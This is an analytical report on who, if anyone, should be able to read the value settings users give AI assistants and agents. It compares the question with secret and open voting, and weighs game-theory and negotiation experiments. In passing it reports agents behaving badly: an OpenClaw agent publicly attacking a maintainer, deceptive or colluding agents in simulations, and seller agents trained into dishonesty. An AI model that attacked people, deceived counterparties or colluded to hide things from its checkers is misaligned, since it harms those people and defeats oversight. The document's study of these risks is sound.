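# Should the values users set for their AI assistants be private, disclosed or auditable?

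## Value settings, the people who might see them, and the two ways of voting

A value configuration is the set of instructions or parameters a user gives an AI assistant to tell it what to care about and how much. It may be one sentence on a settings page or a long text file that a program loads every time it starts. The same model can behave quite differently for two people who configure it differently. *The power of personalized AI*, published by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes customised versions that respond very differently from one another, "very much by design".

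When assistants only answered questions, a user's settings mostly concerned the user. Personal agents, AI systems that act on someone's behalf as well as producing text, have changed that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, down from an entry price of $100. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts its user connects. Meta offers a rival, Muse, and so does the startup Instinct. Agents also post in public. In February 2026, one running on the open-source program OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

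The people who get these emails, orders and posts are dealing with a machine that acts on somebody's instructions, and they usually have no way to read those instructions. The question is whether they, or anyone else, should be able to. In this report, the provider is the company that makes the model behind an assistant. A deployer is an organisation, such as an employer, that runs an assistant for its users. A counterparty is any person or agent that the user's assistant deals with.

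### What a configuration looks like

The most common value setting is the custom instruction, free text that applies to every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the free and cheapest plans and 5,000, about two pages, on the others. A user might write: "When you shop for me, avoid firms with bad labour records, even if it costs a tenth more." Instructions for agents often also limit what the agent may do. *Approvals, security, and privacy*, xAI's guidance for its agent Grok Bot, includes a sample request for a budget recommendation with the line "Do not change the campaign or message the agency." It also recommends explicit boundaries for publishing, spending money and accepting legal terms, among other things.

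Sliders and menus are quicker to use than written instructions but convey less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus marked More, Default and Less for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. These settings control the assistant's manner, so a user who picks less warmth gets interview advice that is just as long and complete but flatter in tone. A priority slider would let users weigh values against each other, such as low prices against animal welfare for an assistant that buys groceries. ChatGPT's menus include no such slider, and Muse appears to lack one too. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can name the agent, give it an avatar and customise how it communicates. For now, someone who wants an assistant to act on a moral or political commitment will generally have to write it out.

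A written value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of what a person values. One might read, "Puts free expression ahead of avoiding offence, except where a joke targets someone's religion." Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that such a profile could be elicited by surveying the person. In their experiments, a language model instead inferred the profile from a sample of the person's ratings, such as whether certain messages were toxic. A second model then used the profile to predict that person's ratings of items it had not seen. On the four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the original ratings. A paragraph of prose can evidently convey a good deal about how someone will judge, which makes it useful but also calls for care about who can read it.

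OpenClaw uses a character file, a plain-text document called SOUL.md that the agent reads at the start of a session. It might include a line such as "Be blunt, keep private things private, and ask before writing to anyone outside the family." The standard template invites the agent to revise the file as it goes along, so the user may have written some of the text and the model the rest.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives some indication of what people would put in such documents. It analysed the answers of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries whom an earlier survey had asked to instruct an AI model how to behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and 49% of them mentioned truthfulness. No other value came up in as many as a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion,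 and some wanted unpopular views. These were quick replies to a survey, and nobody had to live with an AI that followed them. Two human coders who independently labelled the values in a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If trained readers differ over what a 40-word instruction asks for, a landlord or an employer reading one will sometimes misread it.

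### What the provider fixes and what the system infers

Users choose values for their assistants within limits that other people set. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers, where no lower tier may override a higher one. The top tier is law, which rules out, for example, a model personalised to incite genocide. The second is the provider's own policies, which differ between companies. One company might let users tune a model towards far-left or far-right politics, while another might allow only centrist positions. The third tier is the user's own choices within those limits.

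Current products roughly follow this pattern. OpenAI says that changing ChatGPT's personality (to Friendly, Candid or Cynical, for example) does not change the model's capabilities or safety rules. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Custom Rules for Dots, which let a user block particular actions or require approval for them, while sensitive jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user. Deployers add a layer that Kirk and colleagues do not list separately. In Enterprise workplaces, for example, Dots are off until an administrator turns them on.

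In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source repositories for AI companions, assistants and their components, and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. A rule against messaging a user who has said no can be a check that the program runs before it sends anything, or a sentence that the model reads and may or may not follow. The two look the same in conversation, and could look much the same to an outsider who saw only the wording of the rule.

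The settings discussed so far are explicit, meaning that the user wrote or chose them. Assistants also infer preferences from what people say and do. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions and memory as two separate ways to adapt the product. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, likewise has both written instructions and a memory that picks up preferences from past chats. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse remembers what matters to a person, who can tell it to forget specific things. Kirk and colleagues think the difference between explicit and implicit signals is more than technical, because only explicit signals involve the user in conscious reflection. They also think profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system learns traits implicitly.

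Inferred preferences are not strictly part of the value configuration, since the user never stated them, but they still affect the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a saved memory can override or weaken the visible traits of a chosen ChatGPT personality. A visibility rule that covers only explicit settings may therefore give anyone reading them the wrong idea of how the assistant will act, while extending the rule to inferences exposes guesses about users that they may never have seen, let alone endorsed.

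### Who might look, and under what rule

Suppose a tenant's assistant is negotiating a new lease by email. The landlord is the counterparty and would like to know whether the assistant has instructions to bluff. The tenant's partner belongs to the household and will have to live with whatever trade-off the assistant makes between rent and a shorter commute. If the tenant is using an assistant from work, the employer is the deployer and has its own interest in what its systems send out. The provider runs the model and usually holds the settings on its servers, but this is a design choice. Meta has announced a version of Muse, due by the end of 2026, that encrypts data with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not access it. A regulator would probably care much less about this one tenant than about whether thousands of assistants carry instructions to deceive landlords. The public includes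 journalists and researchers, and its claim looks strongest where an assistant publishes things.

Three kinds of rule could govern what these viewers learn.

| Regime | The rule | In the lease negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | Nobody but the user may learn the settings of an identified person | The landlord has only the emails to go on |
| Disclosed | Named others, or everyone, can read an identified user's settings | The landlord reads the instructions, including the highest rent the tenant would accept |
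| Auditable | An authorised party can check stated facts about the settings without anyone publishing them | A checker confirms that no instruction tells the assistant to lie; the landlord learns this but not the rent ceiling |

The example includes a rent ceiling because real configurations mix values with bargaining limits, health details and family matters. A disclosure rule would have to specify which lines of a configuration it covers. The regimes can also coexist, with one applying to counterparties and another to regulators.

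All three concern identified people. A provider could also publish aggregates, such as that 60% of its users tell their assistants to put price first, without exposing any particular user as long as the groups were large. A private regime allows this, much as a secret ballot allows the publication of results. Sorensen and colleagues tested something close to this when they sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared value profile, partly to ease privacy concerns about individual profiles. Two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information about raters on a dataset of toxicity ratings and 51% on a US opinion survey. Clustering did markedly worse on hate speech and moral judgements. These were ratings, not assistant settings, so the figures apply only loosely here, but they suggest that public totals or group descriptions would be fairly informative for some questions.

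Disclosure can also be compulsory or voluntary. A law might require every agent that negotiates contracts to show its instructions, or it might let users choose whether to show them. Even if disclosure is voluntary, a landlord who is not allowed to demand the settings can still favour tenants who offer them. How well this works depends on whether the tenant can produce a receipt, which is proof a person can show others of how they voted or what they set. ChatGPT includes custom instructions in the data that users can export, and anyone can photograph a settings page. Both are weak receipts, since the user can change the text a minute later.

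### Voting aloud and voting in secret

Hardly anyone has studied what happens when other people can see an AI assistant's settings. Voting has a much longer record, because countries have tried both secret voting and open voting, in which others can see each person's choice. In Britain before 1872, voters declared their choice aloud at the poll and clerks wrote it down beside their names in poll books, which local printers often sold. Some American states also took votes by voice. In others, voters handed in tickets that the parties had printed, often in a recognisable colour or size, so bystanders could tell them apart.

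Victoria and South Australia adopted the Australian ballot in 1856. The government printed a single form with every candidate on it, officials handed it out at the polling station, and the voter marked it alone. Britain adopted the system in 1872, and American states began to in 1888. The result was a secret ballot, in which no one can learn how an identified person voted.

Elklit and Maley, a Danish political scientist and a former Australian election official, give three main aims for such secrecy: to protect the privacy of political beliefs, to discourage coercion and to prevent vote-buying. Coercion here means getting people to choose against their will by threatening a loss or withholding something they depend on. An employer who cannot find out how a worker voted cannot make a threat depend on that vote, and a vote buyer cannot tell whether the seller voted as agreed. For the same reason,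 voters themselves must be unable to prove how they voted. A voter who could carry a receipt out of the booth could sell it, or a boss could demand it. A rule that kept AI settings private only by forbidding others to look would not stop users from showing their settings to a buyer or a boss.

Elklit and Maley also conclude that secrecy does not lie on a single scale. One of their two cases of violated secrecy is the Australian government's 2017 postal survey on same-sex marriage. People filled in the form at home, without a booth, where anyone they lived with could watch.

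## The case for keeping settings private

*Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007), by the political philosopher Annabelle Lever, argues that voters would be entitled to secrecy even where nobody threatened or bribed them. The secret ballot is usually defended more narrowly, as a way to stop bribery and intimidation. On that defence alone, a country that had ended both could publish everyone's votes without harming anyone. Lever was replying to John Stuart Mill, who came close to this view in 1861. He thought English voters had little left to fear, and that voting was a trust they exercised for the public and should normally do in the open. Lever's argument matters for AI settings because many of the people who might read a user's configuration have no power to threaten anyone.

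### Why citizens owe one another no explanation

Lever first disputes the idea that people hold their votes in trust for others. People normally hold things in trust for those who cannot act for themselves, and other voters can. Legislators make binding decisions for everyone else, so the public needs to see how they vote, but an ordinary voter only accepts or rejects a candidate every few years and almost never settles the result. Lever therefore treats voting as a right. She does not think this frees people to vote however they like, any more than free speech frees them to incite a crime. She thinks voters have duties but do not have to show their fellow citizens that they have met them.

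Lever opposes making people explain their votes, even if it would make them vote more carefully. This is partly because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about what matters most in life, and making strangers defend their votes to one another is as likely to harden those disagreements as to resolve them. She also thinks that confident, thick-skinned people would cope with having to explain themselves, but timid or inarticulate people might stop voting. Those who voted badly would be publicly humiliated for a mistake that had probably harmed no one.

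Lever (2012), in *Privacy and Democracy*, argues that secrecy is part of equal citizenship as well as a way of protecting it. Citizens are entitled to a say whether or not others approve of them. The secret ballot puts that into practice by letting them vote without asking permission or deferring to anyone's opinion.

Her argument carries over to AI settings roughly as follows:

1. Adults are entitled to run their ordinary affairs, such as shopping, writing letters or looking for a flat, by their own values, without first proving that those values are good ones.
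2. More of these affairs now go through an assistant that works best if the user puts the values in writing.
3. If other people can read what the user wrote, the user must put up with their judgement in order to get the full use of the assistant.
4. People with unpopular views or little confidence will find this harder than others do.
5. A rule that opened everyone's settings would therefore leave people unequally free to act on their values, even if no reader ever made a threat.

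The first premise looks stronger for settings than for votes, because a vote helps to govern other people and a grocery order mostly doesn't. The third is weaker. Users can leave the settings page empty and give instructions job by job, so for now disclosure would be somewhat inconvenient for them but would not shut them out of anything. That could change if employers and public services came to expect everyone to have an agent.

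Lever also limits the argument herself, because she holds that claims to privacy depend on responsibilities. This is why legislators vote openly and why the law may hold parents to account for how they treat their children. By the same reasoning, a mayor whose assistant answers constituents and a landlord whose assistant picks among 400 applicants have weaker claims to keep their assistants' instructions private than a tenant does.

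### Who would actually look

Bernard Manin argues in *Open Voting in General Elections*, a draft of the chapter published as *Why Open Voting in General Elections Is Undesirable* (2015), that open voting would mainly expose voters to people they know. Nobody can read millions of voting records, so people would look up their friends, relatives, neighbours and people they know through work. Supporters of open voting tend to imagine the whole public watching, with its varied interests pushing each voter towards a choice that everyone could accept. Manin sees no reason to think that the actual watchers would be any less selfish, incompetent or malicious than the voter, who would therefore give up some freedom without getting impartial scrutiny in return.

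If votes were public, candidates could also promise a voter a private reward or threaten a private penalty, and then check whether the voter had complied. Manin adds that people with the most resources are best placed to influence anything others do in public, a point he admits is a platitude.

Applied to AI settings, the argument depends on four premises: readers choose whose settings to read; they choose people they know or want something from; they are no fairer than the user; and some of them control something the user needs. All four hold for the tenant in the lease negotiation, whose landlord, partner and employer might each want to read the settings.

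But Manin's argument relied on the limits of human attention, and a language model can read a million configurations cheaply. This changes who does the watching, but it doesn't create the impartial public his opponents describe. Insurers, recruiters, sellers and political campaigns would have the most reason to pay to read everyone's settings. Researchers and journalists might read them for better reasons, but they could often use aggregate data instead.

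The closest evidence from AI products comes from people who share a chatbot subscription and so can read one another's chats. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 such people in South Korea and interviewed 36. Most shared with people they knew, most often family. Respecting privacy was the most common house rule, yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted opening other people's chats. Some were just curious, and one was keeping an eye on a younger sibling. One participant's girlfriend objected after reading a chat in which the participant had asked, following an argument, whether she was at fault.

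Some interviewees preferred to share an account with strangers. One had an offer from friends but felt that sharing with strangers would be more comfortable, because close friends made the participant self-conscious. This is what one would expect if Manin is right. But Song and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and a list of recent chats in a sidebar is much more tempting to read than a settings page. So their figures are weak evidence of how often people would read one another's settings, though they make it more plausible that the readers would be people the user knows.

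### Closer to a diary than to a ballot

An AI assistant's settings can contain almost anything, whereas a ballot records only a choice of candidate. For example, a user might write: "Keep Friday evenings free for Shabbat. Never buy from companies that fund anti-abortion campaigns. My sister doesn't know about Daniel, so leave him out of family emails." These three instructions reveal the user's religion, politics and probably sexuality, and they also involve two other people. Someone who read them would learn more about the user than from a lifetime of the user's votes. This reason for privacy holds even if settings and votes are not comparable in other ways.

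Nobody seems to have published a large sample of real users' value settings, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from the memory that ChatGPT keeps about its users, donated by 80 people. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the entries and psychological information, most often a wish or a goal, in 52%. One such psychological entry records a fear of failure, especially over career decisions. For 54% of participants, the memory held at least one item from the categories that the law treats as especially sensitive, such as health or religion.

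These numbers are rough, since a language model did the labelling and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. More importantly, ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and people might be more guarded in what they write themselves. But a disclosure rule that extended to inferred preferences would expose notes like these.

OpenClaw stores the user's written values and its accumulated notes together on the user's machine. Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity firm, found that malware had copied one user's OpenClaw files, including the character file and the memory files, and called them "a blueprint of the user's life". The malware was not designed to target OpenClaw and had collected files by type and folder name. According to The Hacker News (2026), the character file contained the agent's operating principles and ethical boundaries.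 Hudson Rock's phrase probably suits the memory files better, though the firm only inferred that they held private messages and daily logs. Still, the theft shows that a rule about who may read a file gives little protection if anyone who gets into the laptop can copy it.

The provider could also read a user's settings. Gizmodo's *Signal's Founder Turns His Attention to AI's Privacy Problem* describes Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal. Confer encrypts prompts and responses so that companies and advertisers cannot access them. Keeping settings strictly private would require similar protection, such as the encryption Meta has promised for Muse.

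The private regime protects only identified people, and an experiment in *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that identification is a large part of what people object to. In the experiment, 169 Americans judged messages that passed on private information, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. Participants were less tolerant of identifying details when an AI agent sent the message than when a person did. Those in the role of recipient, reading about somebody else, accepted some detailed messages more readily from an agent if the message identified no one. The experiment tested messages, not settings, but its results fit a rule that depends on whether anyone can tell whose settings they are.

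### People with nothing to hide, and people with something

The most familiar objection is that users whose settings are harmless lose nothing when others read them. This is true for many users. Someone who has asked for fewer emoji and shorter answers has little reason to care.

The case for disclosure is less convincing once a configuration says anything personal. People often keep things private for someone else's sake. Lever gives the example of Oliver Sipple, a gay man in San Francisco who was willing to campaign for gay causes but kept his sexuality from his family out of respect for their feelings and religious beliefs. He was not ashamed, but he still had something to lose. Whether a setting looks harmless also depends on who reads it, and even Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's coders did not always interpret short instructions the same way.

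When people with nothing to hide disclose their settings, they also put pressure on everyone else to do so. If all tenants with innocuous settings show them, landlords will start to treat a refusal as a bad sign, and the remaining tenants will have to reveal their settings or fall under suspicion. The secret ballot avoids this problem because voters may tell anyone how they voted, but nobody can check whether they are telling the truth. A settings export is weak evidence of what a tenant has set, but it is better evidence than a voter's word.

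A more serious objection is that secrecy protects selfish and hostile settings. The concern about selfishness is easier to answer. Mill worried that secret voters would serve themselves when they ought to serve the public. Lever answers that people may properly vote to protect themselves, and sometimes to honour religious or personal duties. The worry is weaker still for settings, since nobody expects a tenant's assistant to pursue the common good when negotiating rent.

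Lever distinguishes hostile beliefs from hostile conduct. If people privately think themselves racially superior, she writes, it is nobody's business as long as they do not promote racial hatred, deny anyone a job or otherwise mistreat people. But a setting can be both belief and conduct. "I don't trust people from that part of town" is an opinion, and it also works as an instruction when someone writes it in the settings of an assistant that ranks rental applicants.

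Part of Lever's case also doesn't apply to AI settings. She argues that forcing people to reveal a badly motivated vote would be disproportionate, because a single vote almost never harms anyone. But one user's instruction to mislead a landlord can work without anyone else's support, and if it does, the landlord bears the whole loss.

Defenders of privacy can answer that the law should target what the assistant did. An applicant who is unfairly refused can complain, and a court might order the landlord to produce the file, as it might order someone to produce a diary. That order would already be an exception to a strictly private regime. This answer works well when the victim knows that something has gone wrong, but poorly when an assistant quietly ranks some applicants last and they never hear why. Lever accepts that privacy has real drawbacks, including selfishness and even coercion, and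 thinks democracies should try to reduce them where possible without violating anyone's rights. I expect most of the pressure for exceptions to come from cases like the silent ranking, where outsiders can't see the harm without seeing the instruction.

### What the private regime predicts

Lever's claim about equal standing is a moral one, so no experiment will settle it. But defenders of privacy also expect people to behave differently when nobody can look, and researchers could test much of that.

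Supporters of private settings expect privacy to lead to more sincere choices, meaning ones that match what a person privately thinks right or prefers. They expect more conformity when settings are visible, with people choosing what others approve of because others will see it, even if nobody threatens them. The interviews by Song and colleagues give some support to this view. Some participants wrote more politely because co-users might read their words, and some deleted chats or took private questions to a separate free account. Others wrote for the audience, including one who polished the English in a request for English practice.

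Researchers could test this directly by asking people to configure an assistant that they will use for a month. The researchers would first measure everyone's values in an anonymous survey, then tell some users that nobody can read their settings, others that a stranger can, and others that their partner or manager can. Defenders of private settings would expect the settings to match the survey best when nobody can read them. If Manin is right about which observers matter, the match will be worse when a partner or manager can read the settings than when a stranger can.

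Such a study would also have to check the chats, because users who know someone is watching their settings may keep them bland and give their real instructions in chat. It should record which lines disappear, because the loss of a line about Shabbat and the loss of an instruction such as "lie if you have to" would both count as less candour, but few people would regret the second.

The prediction that private settings reduce pressure on employees is harder to test, because researchers cannot threaten people's jobs as an experiment. The evidence would have to come from comparing workplaces where managers can read settings with those where they cannot, or from studying a change in the rules, as researchers have done with Chile's elections. Employees under pressure may not admit it in a survey. Managers who cannot read settings might ask for a screenshot instead, and comparing products with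 and without easy export could show how much pressure continues this way.

Privacy probably also makes harm harder to trace. When an agent does something hostile, an outsider who cannot see the settings will struggle to tell whether the user ordered it, the system inferred it from past chats, or the model acted unprompted. The software maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in February could not have told which from the post alone. To measure this effect, researchers could give investigators records of many agents' actions, include the settings with half of the records, and compare how often investigators find the right cause with and without them. If the settings barely help, keeping them private harms victims less than critics fear.

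## The case for disclosing settings

An applicant whom a landlord's assistant quietly ranks last has a grievance but no way of discovering it. Mill's case for open voting in *Considerations on Representative Government*, which Lever was answering, is the classic argument for letting such people see how others use their power.

### Power over others as a trust

Mill argues that nobody can have a moral right to power over other people. Such power is always "in the fullest force of the term, a trust", and whoever has it must use it for the people subject to it. Voting is such a power because it helps decide which laws everybody must obey. A voter therefore owes the public an honest judgement about the common good, as a juror does, and the public may watch to see whether it gets one. Mill adds that if a vote belonged to the voter as a house does, nobody could blame the voter for selling it.

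He thought people without a vote had this claim too. One of his examples is a law letting married women own property. He argued that a man's wife and daughters are entitled to know whether he votes for candidates who support it.

He also expected openness to change how people vote. Many voters prefer one outcome on private grounds and another on public grounds, and would like to admit only to the second. If others can see the vote, the voter has to work out beforehand how to explain it, and this alone discourages choices that have no decent defence. This works even if the onlookers are not wise or fair, which partly answers Manin's objection that they would be no better than the voter.

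Mill would have kept some ballots secret. He thought club members voting on an applicant owe nobody an account, because they are only deciding whose company they want. He also made an exception for elections in which a few people have power over many voters. Open voting then makes voters answer to a landlord or an employer, whose interests may be further from the public's than the voters' own. He thought this was true of the late Roman republic but no longer of the England of his day, partly because a good tenant had become as valuable to his landlord as the landlord was to him.

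Much of this argument can be restated for an assistant that acts on other people. A landlord whose assistant sorts 400 applicants exercises power over them through its settings. If that power is a trust, the applicants are entitled to see the instructions that affect how the assistant treats them, but not the landlord's instructions about birthday presents. A user who tells an assistant which party invitations to accept is more like the club member. The tenant in the lease negotiation falls under the exception, because the landlord who wants to read the tenant's settings controls something the tenant needs. So the argument would let the tenant read the landlord's settings, but not the reverse. Lever, who rejects the trust argument for ordinary votes, reaches a similar position.

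Some recent political theorists have revived the case for open voting. Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *An Open Democracy*, asks why the public may hold representatives, but not voters, to account for how they vote. Seglow, in *Against the Secret Ballot*, argues that people who impose laws on one another should be able to know, in principle, how each of them tried to shape those laws. But Seglow would keep the secret ballot for now, because open voting risks corruption, shame and pressure to vote in socially acceptable ways.

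### Having to defend a choice

Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), reach a conclusion much like Mill's while assuming that voters are mostly selfish. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People mostly act rationally, and what they mostly want is money and the good opinion of others.
2. In a large electorate, one vote almost never decides the result. Suppose a middle-class American in 1988 would be $12,000 better off if George Bush beat Michael Dukakis. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 12,000, which is generous, a vote for Bush is worth one dollar to this person.
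3. Other motives easily outweigh a dollar. If the voter's friends admire concern for the poor, being able to tell them truthfully about a vote for Dukakis may be worth more.
4. So voters do not reliably vote for the outcome they want, even in secret.
5. People who expect to answer for a vote want to be able to defend it. "It suits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they need reasons that other people share, which normally means reasons about the common good.
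6. Open voting therefore encourages people to vote for what they judge best for everyone, provided that it does not also bring bribery, blackmail or intimidation.

They had a mild reform in mind. Several voters would enter the polling station together and might walk to a different booth for each candidate, so that acquaintances could notice their choices. Nobody would keep a record. They would not let voters opt out, because they thought people would do so from laziness or timidity.

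Brennan and Pettit consider the objection that voters would copy their friends or invent a public-spirited excuse for a selfish vote. They reply that most people in a diverse society have friends who disagree with each other, so anyone who tries to please them all will soon look foolish. They also think friends can usually spot an invented excuse. They admit that this may fail in closed, like-minded communities. On the proviso in step 6, they argue that modern electorates are too large to bribe and that laws and unions restrain employers. Where intimidation is a real danger, as they thought it was in Northern Ireland, they would keep the ballot secret.

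Much of the first half of the argument does not apply to assistants. A user's instruction about rent usually decides how their assistant negotiates, so the user has good reason to set what they really want. According to the argument for open voting, ending secrecy gives up very little because secrecy was not producing sincere votes anyway, but disclosing settings would give up more because privacy can produce sincere settings. Step 2 still holds for some settings, such as an instruction to avoid firms with bad labour records, since one shopper rarely changes what a firm does.

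The second half of the argument holds up better. A landlord who has to tell applicants why their old neighbourhood counts against them will need a better reason than "it suits me". But the reply about diverse friends is weak when only one reader matters, such as a tenant's landlord or an employee's manager. A configuration is also a written record, which Brennan and Pettit took care to avoid.

### When each side can read the other's rules

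The arguments from voting concern what users owe to other people. Users may also benefit from showing their settings, because an assistant can sometimes get them a better result if the other side can read its rules.

Suppose each assistant in the lease negotiation can either answer questions honestly or bluff. In each cell below, the first number is the tenant's payoff and the second is the landlord's.

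| | Landlord's assistant is honest | Landlord's assistant bluffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant's assistant is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tenant's assistant bluffs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the landlord's assistant is honest, the tenant gets 3 from honesty and 5 from bluffing. If it bluffs, the tenant gets 0 from honesty and 1 from bluffing. The tenant does better by bluffing in both cases, and the same is true for the landlord. So both bluff and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

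Suppose each assistant can read the other's rule before it acts, and both have this rule: "Be honest if the other assistant's rule is identical to mine. Otherwise bluff." The rules match, so both are honest and each side gets 3. If the tenant changes their assistant's rule to "always bluff", the landlord's assistant sees the difference and bluffs too, which leaves the tenant with 1. No other rule would get the tenant more than 3, because any change makes the landlord's assistant bluff. If the rules were hidden, the tenant could switch to "always bluff" and get 5.

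The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can gain by replacing only their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that mutual bluffing remains an equilibrium too, because a player who is honest with a committed bluffer ends up worse off. The matching rule is also fragile, because a stray comma in either program would end the cooperation. Later theorists dealt with this by designing programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them.

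Readable rules do not guarantee a fair bargain either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. For example, the landlord's assistant might bluff at random half the time with tenants whose assistants promise to stay honest regardless, and always bluff with everyone else. On average, a tenant who accepts these terms gets 1.5 and the landlord gets 4, while a tenant who refuses gets 1.

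Cooperation can also harm people outside the deal. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. When programs could fully see each other, every population sampled ended up fully cooperative, and cooperation generally fell when they could see less. The researchers treat this as a warning because AI agents that are supposed to check one another might cooperate to hide things. Similarly, two landlords' pricing assistants could read each other's rules and cooperate to keep rents high.

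These were short formal programs, whereas an assistant's settings are mostly prose. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for a repeated game with the payoffs in the table and read their opponents' programs. The models understood such code fairly well, and the best was right up to 88% of the time about whether a program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated.

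But visibility did not always lead to cooperation. In a simulation of which agents would spread, the population could settle either on agents told to avoid deception or on agents told to use it. In a second game, in which agents collected coins on a grid, those that maximised only their own payoff took over. The programs also read each other's code less after the first round, as the models adapted to how their opponents had played. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which can sustain cooperation even when rules are hidden.

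Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, came closer to visible value settings by using rules written in ordinary English. One player has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other player or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short document. A language model reads both documents and then follows the one from the player with the money. The model made 81 decisions, covering every possible pairing of nine documents.

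The document that shared only with players who would share in return scored highest. The always-keep document came last because only one of the nine shared with it. The always-share document did almost as badly, coming eighth. Four of the nine took everything from it, mostly because their rules rewarded only players who were choosy about whom they shared with. Two other models repeated the exercise and agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result does not depend on one model's reading.

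The result depends on which documents were in the pool and on a scoring system in which receiving one share made up for giving about five. Glass also warns that a model may occasionally misread a cooperative document as a hostile one. More importantly for real assistants, the model always followed the document that the other side had seen. If users could show one file and run another, others would have little reason to trust the file they were shown.

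### What a seller does with a buyer's limit

Negotiators who trust each other still have to divide the gains. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 for a bicycle and a seller will accept as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of 40. If neither side has an advantage, they might settle at about 80, which gives each of them 20. A standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, also gives a price of 80 when each side knows the other's limit. It maximises the product of the two gains, (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60), where *p* is the price. The product is 400 at a price of 80 and 175 at 95.

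If only the buyer's limit is visible, the seller can ask for 98 and refuse to go lower. The buyer gains 2 by accepting and nothing by walking away, and doesn't know that the seller would have taken 60. So the price moves from about 80 towards 100. At 98, disclosure has transferred 18 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value.

Designers of negotiating agents already take this risk into account. For instance, the buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, forbids the agent to reveal its limit in messages to the seller. Users do give their agents this kind of information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, where AI agents traded on behalf of about 70 of the company's employees. The employees told their agents what prices they hoped for and how they wanted to negotiate,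 and the agents closed 186 deals. Anyone who could read all those instructions would have had a large advantage.

Language models don't always use that advantage, however. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five off-the-shelf models bargain with copies of themselves. When the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer had only a range for the seller's, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the gain, although theory predicted that the seller would take most of it. In the bicycle example, those shares would mean a price of roughly 72 to 77. The buyers usually opened with very low offers, and the sellers conceded too readily.

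It would be unwise to rely on this. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to make as much money as possible as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, prices rose by 35% or 47% of the total gain, depending on the training method, which is 14 or 19 in the bicycle example. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. Training also made the sellers less honest, according to another model that rated their messages. A company that sells through AI agents has an incentive to train them this way.

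Showing both limits is fairer in principle, but Erdogan and colleagues found mixed results when they tried it with ten models. In one set of negotiations, the agents learned either both exact limits or only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. With six messages per negotiation, knowing the exact limits improved the scores of seven models and worsened those of the other three, on a measure that rewarded both reaching agreement and sharing the gain evenly. With xAI's Grok 4.7, agreements rose from 80% to 100%, but the agent that moved first took most of the gain. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, showing everyone's limits also prevented some deals, because sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less. Traders using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64% when they knew the exact figures.

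### Commitments, priorities and weak spots

The settings that help a user when disclosed are mostly commitments to deal fairly, such as "Don't lie about competing offers", "Keep to whatever we agree" and "Answer honestly if the other side does". The last is probably the safest to disclose, because it depends on the other side's honesty, and the always-share document in Glass's game did so badly. "Be generous whatever they do" is also a commitment, but a hostile reader could see from it that they can take advantage of the user without consequence.

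Showing priorities can help too. If a tenant cares more about a short notice period than about parking, and the landlord cares more about parking, telling each other so lets them make a trade they would otherwise have missed. In one hand-picked example from Erdogan and colleagues, two agents exchanging goods obtained half the possible gain when each knew only its own values, all of it when each also knew the other's ranking, and three quarters when they knew the exact values. But when there were ten kinds of goods to trade, knowing exact values led to better results than rankings alone for nine of the ten models and made little difference for the other. The case for showing what one wants is therefore stronger in more complicated deals, as long as this does not also reveal the worst terms one would accept.

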